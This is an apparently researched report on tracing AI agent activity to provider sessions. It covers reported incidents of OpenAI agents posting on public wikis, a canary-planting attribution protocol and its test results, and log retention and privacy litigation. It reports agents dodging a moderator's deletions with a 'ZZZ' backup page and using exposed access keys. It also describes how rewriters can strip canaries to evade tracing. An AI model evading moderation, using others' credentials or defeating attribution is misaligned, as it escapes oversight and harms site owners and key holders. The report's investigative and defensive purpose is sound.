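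The searches turned up a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that investigators also found more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer task on simple text-sharing sites. They found two Polish tech workers' personal websites and link shorteners at two universities as well.

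| Who counted | Sites with likely agent activity |
|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer | At least 10 |
| Swarmchasers, a volunteer group | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 not previously disclosed |
| Von Arx's group | 23 not previously reported |

The investigators used different methods and were still searching when they gave these figures. Many finds consisted of only a handful of posts, so the total depends on how much evidence is required to count a site. It may also depend on whether wikis on the same host are counted separately, since one Austrian host runs six of the affected wikis. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

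Investigators could not tie most of the new sites to any company. In some cases they traced the activity to Azure, but many of the links relied on the posts' resemblance to those on DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI had acknowledged. Those links would fail if the match were wrong. OpenAI didn't tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. On September 17, it published reports on six more incidents under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

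### From a post to a session

Even on DseWiki, an outsider can't tell which session wrote a particular post. The 3,700 names don't show how many sessions there were, because an agent could use several names or share one with other agents. Network addresses don't reliably distinguish the agents either, because many programs can share an address.

DeGraff found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online, then used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI website. Sorting a log by key would attribute these requests to the wrong people, as with the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

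OpenAI was in a much better position to trace the posts. The wiki's edit history gives each post's text and date, and the session that wrote it should contain the same text in a request to the wiki. OpenAI could therefore search its logs for the wiki's address or an unusual page name, much as it found the Hugging Face attackers' transcripts by searching for the place where they left messages. The wiki agents' transcripts would also contain their reasoning, which Von Arx and colleagues say would reveal much more about their motives.

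### Imitated and altered posts

Anyone can write on an open wiki under any name, so people can pose as agents. They already do so on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people can post there through agent accounts, and cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

Publishing the evidence makes imitation easier, because the report and its dataset contain the names, phrases and page titles that investigators search for. A hoaxer can copy them onto another site to make the incident look bigger. A matching string is therefore strong evidence in a post from June, but almost worthless in one that could date from after September 4.

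A subtler forger could add a few invented lines, such as a plan to attack a hospital, to a genuine transcript. The names, the task and the repeated strings would all pass inspection because most of the text would be real, so a checker who looks only for familiar features will miss the added lines. Malicious code added to a watermarked function poses the same problem.

A dated edit history helps against both tricks. The wiki's software records when it received each edit, and a visitor can't choose that date. If the June version of a page lacks the hospital plan and a September version has it, someone added it between those versions. A screenshot or pasted transcript has no such history, so a careful reader would look for the passage in the original page's old versions.

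A very short insertion might fall below DseWiki's 64-character threshold and leave no saved version of its own in the history. Whoever runs the server could also change the stored dates or text, though copies held by others reduce this risk. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database on the day the report came out. Comparing the wiki with either copy can reveal changes made after that, but not changes made before the researchers collected the posts.

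### What the site's host could do

The people running DseWiki had to deal with the posts months before anyone publicly identified the agents. A moderator deleted pages, and the agents adapted. On June 19, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

The moderator could have written to OpenAI because of the names, but had no proof that they were genuine. The moderator would have had a stronger basis for sending Microsoft a complaint with the addresses and times, since Microsoft could look up its customer. If the agents had signed their web requests, as registered shopping agents can, the moderator could have identified a company to contact from the log.

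A host that can't contact the agents' operator can still lock the wiki or block the agents' IP addresses. Locking would have disrupted little on a site with two edits a year, but on a busy wiki it would stop contributors from editing. Blocking Azure's addresses would also shut out its other customers, and agents with access to other networks could return. Only the operator could stop the agents on every site at once.

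After OpenAI's acknowledgment, Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on September 9 that the company had still not contacted him. By then, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### A wiki that publishes its visitors' addresses

DseWiki's host publishes visitors' network addresses in its server logs, which allowed the researchers to see both the Azure traffic and the visits from OpenAI. But the logs also expose programmers who used the wiki for its original purpose and people who only read it. An address can reveal a visitor's employer or approximate location.

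Agents can also expose other people's secrets in a public log. They requested one Vanderbilt University campus news address tens of thousands of times, and their requests appeared on a public statistics page. The requests included FBI crime-data queries and one user's access key.

Von Arx and colleagues warn readers that visiting the original wiki will publicly log their addresses. They offer a copy that leaves out human contributions, except for moderators' deletions of agents' posts, and they have tried to remove personal information from it. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* also gives the exposed addresses as the reason for releasing redacted data. The copy is enough for studying what the agents wrote, but anyone who wants to check the visits from OpenAI independently probably has to open the original site and expose their own address.

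## Searching a provider's logs for planted text

The moderator of DseWiki could read what the agents wrote but could not search OpenAI's logs for the sessions that produced it. Someone in that position could add a unique sentence to a page that the agents kept rereading, note when they read the page, and ask OpenAI which session received the sentence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a protocol and tests it in conversations, on web pages and in hacking exercises.

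### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

The victim of a scam agent sees the agent's messages, and the owner of an attacked server sees the requests sent to it, but neither can tell which account is paying for the model. The provider knows the account and can log the model calls, but it usually can't see what the harness does with the model's output, because the harness runs on the operator's machines. For example, a model call that drafts a friendly message about a parcel could come from a courier company or a scammer.

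A complaint that an agent tried to cheat a customer at three o'clock therefore gives the provider nothing to search for. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the same stolen credential happened to appear in both companies' records. Chocron and colleagues want investigators to create such a shared item deliberately, by putting a canary into something the agent reads.

### Why a watermark usually can't name the account

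A watermark travels in the opposite direction from planted text, from the model to the victim. An ordinary watermark uses the same key for all of a provider's customers, so it can show that the provider's model wrote a message but not whose account produced it. Chocron and colleagues conclude that watermarks can't solve the problem.

A separate mark for each user or session would get around this, given enough text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines such a scheme for users. Its Trace function takes a text and returns the users whose marked output produced it. Trace must return no users if the basic test finds no watermark. A stronger definition also covers a limited number of users who work together to defeat the scheme.

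An agent's messages are often short, and many of its actions, such as opening a file, contain almost no text to mark. An investigator who plants a canary can choose how long to make it.

### From planting to a list of candidates

Suppose an agent poses as a bank's fraud department in chats with customers. An investigator pretends to be a customer and mentions an invented case number, KX-4471-QD, at 14:03. If the harness passes the message to the model, the number enters the provider's log under the scammer's account. It will probably appear there several times, because each later model call normally includes the conversation so far.

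The investigator gives the provider the number and the time. The investigator may not know which company's model the agent uses, and so may have to ask several providers. Each provider searches only the sessions that were active around 14:03. If several sessions match, the provider ranks them by strength of match and gives its abuse staff a short list to review. The staff can warn the operator or, where the law allows, give the account details to the investigator.

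If the agent decides whom to contact, the investigator has to predict where it will go next and place the canary there. This is easiest when the agent keeps harassing the same person or checking the same page. It is harder when the agent is working through a company's staff directory, and harder still when the investigator knows only what kind of target the agent prefers. The investigator also needs to record when the agent reads the canary, for example with a server that logs each request for a file. Chocron and colleagues approximated this situation with web pages they controlled, but did not fully test agents whose next move was uncertain.

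How long a search takes depends on how many sessions were active during the period being searched, not on the size of the whole log. The researchers timed searches of up to 13,000 sessions. Searching tokens, the form in which providers already store the model's input, was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. A large provider would have far more sessions to check but could divide the work among many machines.

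### Exact text and recognisable habits

The invented case number is a lexical canary, an exact string that the provider can find with an ordinary text search. A long random string has almost no chance of appearing in an unrelated session. When the harness passed conversations on unchanged, the researchers found nearly all of these strings, with almost no false matches.

Web pages are less dependable because many agents clean them before the model reads them, which can delete text that visitors don't see. Identifiers in the visible text survived more often, and each kind survived more than 60% of the time even under the harshest of seven cleaning methods.

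Paraphrasing can also remove exact strings. In the paper's first version, from May 2026, only about 20% survived when a second model reworded the conversation. An appendix to the same version gives a survival rate of about 60%, with no explanation for the difference.

A semantic canary is a property of the text's meaning or style. In a conversation, the investigator might repeatedly concede a point and then withdraw the concession, or give very precise figures where rough ones would do. A web page might resemble a library catalogue or a sports club's site. Such a property can survive rewording, but the provider has to train a program, called a classifier, to recognise it, and the classifier makes mistakes.

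Even a correct match can lead to the wrong person. If the canary is on a public page, a stranger may ask a chatbot to summarise that page during the same minute. Someone could also send the planted text to another person's agent. In both cases the session's log would contain the canary, so the provider's staff need to check that it also contains the harmful action.

### Requiring several matches

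Many innocent sessions will contain any one habit or topic. The investigator therefore plants *k* properties, and the provider reports a session only if it finds at least *m* of them. If the classifier recognises each planted property with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding the session is

P(at least *m*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *m* to *k*

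Here C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *k* properties. Replacing *p* with the chance that the classifier finds a given property in an unrelated session gives the false-positive rate. The table assumes five planted properties and uses invented probabilities of 90% for planted sessions and 5% for unrelated ones.

| Matches required | Planted session found | Unrelated session wrongly reported |
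|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Planting more canaries than a match requires is useful because some will be lost. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up with no named author, tested this on 200 artificial chats that a second model had reworded. When the rule required two matches, planting three properties instead of two raised recovery from 47.5% to 78.5%. Requiring all three to match lowered recovery to 32%. The classifier was a set of keyword lists, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact figures.

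The investigator draws the *k* properties at random from a longer list and tells only the provider which ones. The list can be public, because an operator who knows it still can't tell which features of a page an investigator added. A list of 28 properties contains 98,280 different sets of five, and each property is supposed to look normal in its setting. To be safe, the operator would have to alter many ordinary features, including some that the agent needs for its task.

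Suppose a rewriter removes *r* of the *n* properties on the list without knowing which ones the investigator planted. The chance that it removes exactly *x* of the planted ones is

P(*x*) = C(*k*, *x*) C(*n* − *k*, *r* − *x*) / C(*n*, *r*)

If the list has 28 properties and the rewriter removes seven, there is about an 8% chance that it removes at least three of the five planted ones. A provider whose rule requires three matches would then miss the session.

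Keeping the choice of which properties to plant secret also makes the provider's search more precise than anyone else's. In the hacking exercises, the researchers planted seven properties and required five matches to flag a session. The provider, which counted only those seven, wrongly flagged 3.8% of unmarked sessions, while someone who counted any five matches from the full list would have wrongly flagged 62.7%.

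### Tests in conversations, on web pages and in hacking exercises

Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct wrote both sides of the 12-message conversations, which ranged from customer support to romance scams. It then reworded some of the human side's messages to add writing habits from a list of 30. The evaluation covered 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. The classifier used the internal activity of the same Qwen model, recorded while that model processed the text.

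The web test used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote pages to add characteristics from a list of 28 topics and page types. A small language model learned to recognise these characteristics.

In the cyber test, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into 15 deliberately vulnerable websites and find a hidden code in each. The researchers added the same kinds of characteristics to the sites' pages. The cyber test was the only one of the three in which an agent chose its own actions.

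| Setting | Planted session found, *k* = 5 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery rates are almost the same, but the web search would wrongly report about seven times as many unrelated sessions as the conversation search. The first version of the paper used a different list of web properties and found almost no false matches on web pages when it required at least two of five.

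The cyber figure comes from only 28 marked sessions, of which the search found 27, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for this test after seeing how each setting performed. At the strictest setting they tried, with seven properties planted, the false-positive rate was 0.1%, but the search found only 71.9% of marked sessions.

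### When the operator rewrites incoming text

An operator who suspects a canary can have a second model rewrite everything before the agent's own model reads it. Chocron and colleagues tested one rewriter that did not have the list of properties and another that had it and tried to replace each property it found with a different one.

In conversations, the uninformed rewriter made little difference, but the informed one reduced recovery to 19.2%. The researchers told the informed rewriter which properties the provider's own classifier had found in each message, which a real operator would not normally know. Planting more properties improved recovery. With nine in each conversation, the search still found 92% of sessions after informed rewriting when it required two matches, but only 47% when it required four.

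Rewriting reduced recovery less in the hacking exercises. With seven planted properties and five required matches, recovery was 100% without rewriting, 96.9% with the uninformed rewriter and 84.4% with the informed one. For web pages, with three matches required out of five, the first version of the paper reported that recovery fell from nearly 100% to 82% when the rewriter knew the list.

The protocol's main defence against rewriting is that it should also damage the agent's work. The best evidence comes from the tests with exact strings. Without a rewriter, the agent solved 23 of 45 hacking exercises (51%). With a rewriter that looked for planted identifiers, the agent solved four (9%), and between 50% and 77% of the identifiers still got through, depending on where they were. A rewriter given no information about canaries reduced the success rate to 27%.

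It is much less clear whether removing semantic canaries harms the agent. The agent solved 46% of exercises without planted properties. With five planted properties, it solved 21% without a rewriter, 18% with the uninformed rewriter and 25% with the informed one. There is no obvious reason why the informed rewriter would help the agent, so differences of a few points between groups of 28 sessions are probably due to chance and can't establish that removal does harm.

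### What the classifier may be recognising

Adding properties to a page also makes it longer and more varied, so a classifier could use those differences to tell marked pages from unmarked ones without recognising the properties the investigator planted. The usual way to rule this out is to compare marked pages with unmarked pages of the same length, but Chocron and colleagues did not make this comparison.

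In the hacking exercises, the classifier found an average of 24.7 of the 28 properties in marked sessions, although the researchers had planted at most seven. In unmarked sessions, at the sensitivity they chose, it found an average of 6.3. If the classifier reports 25 of the 28 properties, seven properties chosen at random will include at least five of those 25 about 99% of the time. A high recovery rate in this test is therefore weak evidence that the search can pick out one investigator's canaries. If two investigators planted different sets on the same day, each one's search might match the other's agent.

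The unmarked websites were also simple templates, while real sessions often include long and varied pages that might trigger many more false matches. The researchers did not run the unmarked cyber sessions through the rewriters either, so they don't know whether rewriting creates properties that nobody planted.

In the conversation test, the same model wrote the chats, inserted the habits, reworded the text and supplied the signals for the classifier. Real people and other companies' models may write differently enough to change the results, and the researchers recommend testing combinations of different models.

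### One session among 100,000

If 100,000 sessions are active when an agent reads the canary and the false-positive rate is 0.2%, the search will return about 200 unrelated sessions and at most one correct session. A session picked at random from these would have at most about a 0.5% chance of being the right one.

The measured rates with five planted properties are higher than 0.2%. At those rates, a search of 100,000 sessions would return about 1,500 wrong candidates for conversations, 3,600 for hacking and 10,600 for web pages. Ranking helps if the right session matches more strongly than the others, but a reviewer would still need other evidence, such as a model call that drafted the exact message the victim received.

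A more precise time also shortens the list. If only 5,000 sessions were active in the search window, a 0.2% rate would give ten wrong candidates. The investigator can also plant a new set of properties later and search again. If the errors in the two searches were independent, an unrelated session active both times would have a 0.0004% chance of matching twice, or 0.4 sessions in 100,000. But a long session with many topics might match by mistake both times.

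A random string largely avoids this problem, so it makes sense to try one first and use semantic canaries if the string doesn't appear. Failing to find the string doesn't rule out the provider's customers, because a rewriter may have removed it.

### Agents and artifacts out of reach

A canary works only while the agent being traced is still reading new text. Suppose the bank's fraud team finds a phishing page that an agent built last month. Planting text in a copy of the page would not help, because the session that built the page has ended. The team could enter a fake customer reference in the page's form, but this would help only if an agent read the submissions, and that agent's session might not be the one that built the page.

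A saved conversation is more useful than a finished artifact. The protocol lets investigators search for a long phrase that the agent has already read, as long as the phrase appears in only one session from that period. A victim who kept the chat could therefore supply their own messages and the times they sent them. Any search requires that the provider still have the log. A semantic search also requires a classifier's input from that period, which the provider may keep only briefly.

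OpenAI (2025) tells government agencies that it may not keep records unless an agency asks it to preserve them. If asked, it will preserve a user's data for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. Agencies may find it hard to make such a request before anyone knows which user is involved.

If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there is no provider to ask. A provider can also refuse to take part, and the protocol assumes that participating providers search honestly. Even a correct match may lead only to an operator such as a website builder, which would have to find the customer in its own records. If an operator spreads a campaign over many accounts, investigators have to combine the results themselves, because the protocol traces one session at a time.

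### Who may ask for a search

The same technique could expose people who have done nothing wrong. For example, someone could plant text on a dissident's website and ask a provider who had used an AI model to read it. Chocron and colleagues recognise that their protocol could enable surveillance and retaliation. They would therefore accept search requests only from registered organisations, such as police forces or companies with a legitimate interest. Victims would report to one of these organisations. The provider would authenticate and record every request, and review the matches before it disclosed a name or acted against an account. The researchers also say a match should never trigger enforcement automatically.

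These safeguards control who can request a search and what they receive, but the provider's software still has to examine every session in the window, including those of thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Civil liberties groups object to similar searches of other records.

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how US investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify an unknown user. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who revealed specific ChatGPT prompts and some of the responses. OpenAI apparently complied. The request was narrow, covering only the account that had entered one particular prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses, so Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely.

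By contrast, a "reverse" warrant is used to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was in a certain place. Pfefferkorn's example is a warrant for everyone who looked up a street address, which might cover an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A search for a random planted string is closer to the ChatGPT warrant, while a search for writing habits that returns 200 candidates looks more like a reverse warrant.

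US law on these searches is unsettled. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from a company. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case, which covered a particular area, was reasonable. NACDL, an association of US criminal defence lawyers, argues that AI prompts deserve the same protection as search queries, and notes that the supreme courts of Colorado and Pennsylvania disagree about whether search queries are private. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist bulk demands for chats.

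Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) infers from the laws cited in the ChatGPT warrant application that the government treats prompts and responses as the contents of electronic communications. OpenAI gives US agencies such content only with a warrant or its equivalent, but accepts a subpoena for other account information. A canary request doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the investigator may want only an account name, but the provider has to search the contents of many people's sessions to find it.

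OpenAI's rules also require government requests to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. A random string that only one session received might meet this test, but a set of writing habits probably would not. A bank acting on its own would have even more difficulty making a successful request. In *Civil user data requests*, OpenAI asks for identifying details such as an email address and says it may reject overly broad requests.

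The protocol also assumes that the provider will not alert the operator during an investigation. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice or circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger. An investigator who wants to keep watching an active agent may therefore need a court order that forbids the notice.

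## ChatGPT logs in court and the privacy cost of keeping sessions

Asking a provider to search for a canary, or following the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer in a commit, only works if the session is still stored. But once a company stores sessions, other people can demand them for other purposes. The best-documented example is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. Other news publishers have brought similar suits. The publishers want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and much of the evidence would be in the conversations of users who have nothing to do with the case.

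### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

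In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it had kept. A second *Order* (2025) rejected this argument with the example of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If users did this, the deleted chats would contain more copying than the others, and a sample of the remaining chats would understate it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Someone who used an AI agent for phishing would have at least as much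 reason to delete the session.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) says the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

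Wang had told OpenAI that the preservation order was "not forever", and it lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of September 26. OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

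The same agreement contains a much narrower duty, which covers accounts associated with about 90 websites listed by the publishers, many of them obscure news sites. OpenAI searched for these accounts and agreed to preserve their logs from then on, wherever the users were. The search linked websites to accounts without any mark on the sites' pages. How the search worked isn't described in the agreement. If OpenAI relied on email addresses, it would have missed anyone who had signed up with ordinary webmail.

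### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine a sample of the chats OpenAI had kept. They first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats.

The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers could have the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) offered to search it for passages from the publishers' articles and hand over the conversations that matched. Software would sort the rest into categories of use, so nobody would have to read them. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

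Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025. Those containing the publishers' text could support the publishers' claims. The others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. Wang considered users' privacy concerns sincere but thought users were protected because the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the data.

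Stein affirmed the decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein found that ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests than the callers because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business (ruling quoted in News Plaintiffs, 2026). Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* reports that he also found no case law requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

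OpenAI's strongest objection was that de-identification doesn't make a conversation safe to disclose. The company's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not private information that doesn't identify anyone directly, such as source code, medical details or a trading strategy. Together, these details can also identify a person. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its employees' chats with OpenAI's models, partly to protect the same kind of information.

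Removing too much can make the logs hard to search. OpenAI first produced the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers complained that it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

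In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they said had deleted logs despite the preservation order and concealed how well it could search its records. They also said that OpenAI had to replace about 5% of the conversations chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial.

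### What remains after a week, a month and a year

The filings also show that a stored session can be hard to find. The publishers say that OpenAI holds new logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. OpenAI says it can search only limited information about a compressed conversation, such as its date, until it unpacks the full text. If a bank supplies a sentence from a scam chat, OpenAI may therefore find the session quickly in the first month, but slowly or not at all after that. For old logs, a session identifier would be more useful than a quoted sentence, if it is among the details that stay searchable.

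Whether the session still exists depends mainly on the account type. The table uses OpenAI's published terms and the terms that Anthropic and Google had in late 2025. Any of the three companies may keep data longer for legal or security reasons.

| Account | After a week | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, chat not deleted | Available | Available | Available |
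| The same, deleted on the first day | Possibly still in storage | Gone | Gone |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Up to the customer's administrators | Up to the administrators | Up to the administrators |
| OpenAI API | In OpenAI's logs | About to disappear or gone | Gone |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Never stored | Never stored | Never stored |
| Claude consumer account, training allowed | Available | Available | Available, for up to five years |
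| Claude API | Usually available | Gone | Gone |
| Gemini app, default setting | Available | Available | Available, for up to 18 months |
| Gemini API | Available | Available, for 55 days | Gone |

Anthropic keeps Claude chats for five years if users allow it to train on them, and for 30 days if they don't. It can also keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag the session for breaking the rules. This makes a phisher's session more likely to be kept than an ordinary one, but only if the systems flag it before Anthropic deletes it.

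The API rows matter most for agents, because many harnesses and website builders use the model through the API. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was OpenAI's own, so the company still had the session when it documented the incident eight weeks later. If an ordinary API customer had run the agent on June 18, OpenAI's copy would have been due for deletion around July 18, more than three weeks before the company documented the incident. The customer might have kept a log, but an investigator would have to identify the customer before asking for it.

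Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider never keeps a copy of the session. It presumably still knows which account it billed, but a search for a canary or a copied passage would find nothing. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such an agreement. When they have one, the only complete record of what an agent did may be in the operator's own systems.

Critics of OpenAI's position in the lawsuit think it should have kept less data in the first place. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*) that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. This is sound advice if the data's only purpose is to answer the user, but it is harder to apply to attribution because nobody knows in advance which session an investigator will need.

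### Sessions that became public

Stored sessions can also reach strangers outside court. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users have also published their own sessions without realising how many people would see them.

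ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a web link. In 2025, it also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the shared page. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some of which discussed mental health or other intimate subjects. OpenAI removed the checkbox within a day or so and worked with search engines to take down the results. But people had already copied some of the conversations, and the news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations. The links contained no names, but many users had typed identifying details into the chats.

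This happened because users had ticked a box, not because of a break-in, but many probably thought "share" meant sharing with one person. A session link in a public commit carries a similar risk if anyone with the address can open the session. It is much safer to require a login and show the log only to people with a reason to see it.

Transcripts of coding agents are riskier to publish than ordinary chats because the user hasn't written most of the text. Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program can't connect to its database. The agent prints the settings file, which contains the database password, and then runs a query that returns twenty customers' names and addresses. The transcript would include all of this, along with any remark the developer typed between requests, such as "the client won't notice". The commit might change only one line and contain none of it.

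Some programmers nevertheless publish their transcripts so that others can learn from them or check how the code was made. Willison has released a tool that turns Claude Code sessions into web pages. If a published transcript contains a password, the developer has to replace the password. Deleting the page isn't enough, because automated scanners may have copied the password within minutes.

The available measurements of leaked secrets cover code repositories, not transcripts. The security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million new secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in public GitHub commits in 2024. In a sample of repositories where developers used Copilot, 6.4% had leaked at least one secret, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. Copilot may not have caused the difference, since the projects that use it may differ in other ways. Transcripts could well contain more secrets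 than commits, because developers usually look over code before they commit it and may never read a transcript of several hundred pages.

### Links that reveal less

A provider can link an artifact to a session without letting everyone who finds the link read the session. The simplest way is to mark each artifact with a new random number that only the provider can connect to a session. California's law on marks in generated images similarly keeps personal data out of public checking tools. If a bank's fraud team found such a number in a phishing page, it could report the number to the provider, which could suspend the account the same day. The team couldn't read the prompts or tell from the numbers alone that two pages came from the same session. The provider could also keep the table of numbers for longer than the transcripts. Once the transcripts were deleted, a number would still lead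 to an account, but nobody could check what the user had asked for.

The provider could instead store only a digest of the transcript and leave the transcript with the user or operator, who can produce it if a dispute arises. This suits a company that wants to prove its agent followed instructions, but it is nearly useless against a phisher, who can claim to have lost the transcript. It also rules out canary searches, because a digest doesn't reveal whether the conversation contains a particular phrase.

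A holder may want to prove that a session included a particular message without disclosing the rest. The software can compute a digest of each message, combine the digests in pairs, compute a digest of each pair, and repeat until only one is left, which the provider stores. To prove one message out of 1,000, the holder reveals the message and about ten digests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and anyone can then recompute the stored digest. As with the fields of a payment mandate, each message needs a random salt, because outsiders could otherwise guess short messages from their digests.

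Redaction can preserve more of a session's usefulness than OpenAI's first attempt did if it keeps the identity of each event. The software leaves the time, the event number and the tool, and replaces each sensitive value with a code computed from the value and a secret key. The same value always gets the same code:

```
09:14:02   event 17   read file      secret [K-81c2]
09:14:05   event 18   write file     name   [N-3f9a]
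09:15:40   event 31   web request    secret [K-81c2]
```

Consistent codes let an investigator see that the agent read a secret and sent the same secret to a website 98 seconds later, without revealing the secret. This may be enough to reconstruct a break-in. It won't show whether the user requested the theft or a web page planted the instruction, because that depends on the words in the session. Two companies that want to compare records, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did, would also have to generate the codes with the same key. Consistent codes also make people easier to identify. AOL had given each user a number, which let the reporters read all of one woman's searches together.

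Providers can also delete sessions quickly by default and preserve particular ones on request. The agreement about the 90 websites works this way from September 2025 onwards, and it affects far fewer people than the order it replaced. Investigators can follow an active suspect, or secure a session if they notice the harm within the retention period. If the harm surfaces later, as in the Medicare case, the session has already been deleted. Investigators also lose the sessions of the hypothetical user who reads about the lawsuit and deletes everything, unless their request arrives before the deletion is complete.

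Finally, the provider can keep full sessions but disclose them only under legal process, such as a warrant or a court order. Police could still build a criminal case, and a publisher or a fraud victim could sue. The provider could also act on a complaint without showing anyone the session. But a wiki moderator would have to go to court just to learn whose agents are flooding the site. Legal process also doesn't guarantee a narrow disclosure, since a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations.

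OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI can't read them. Automated systems would still look for safety problems, and only serious cases would reach human reviewers. For ordinary chats, a session link might then reveal an account and a time but no readable text.

### Anonymous authors and wrong matches

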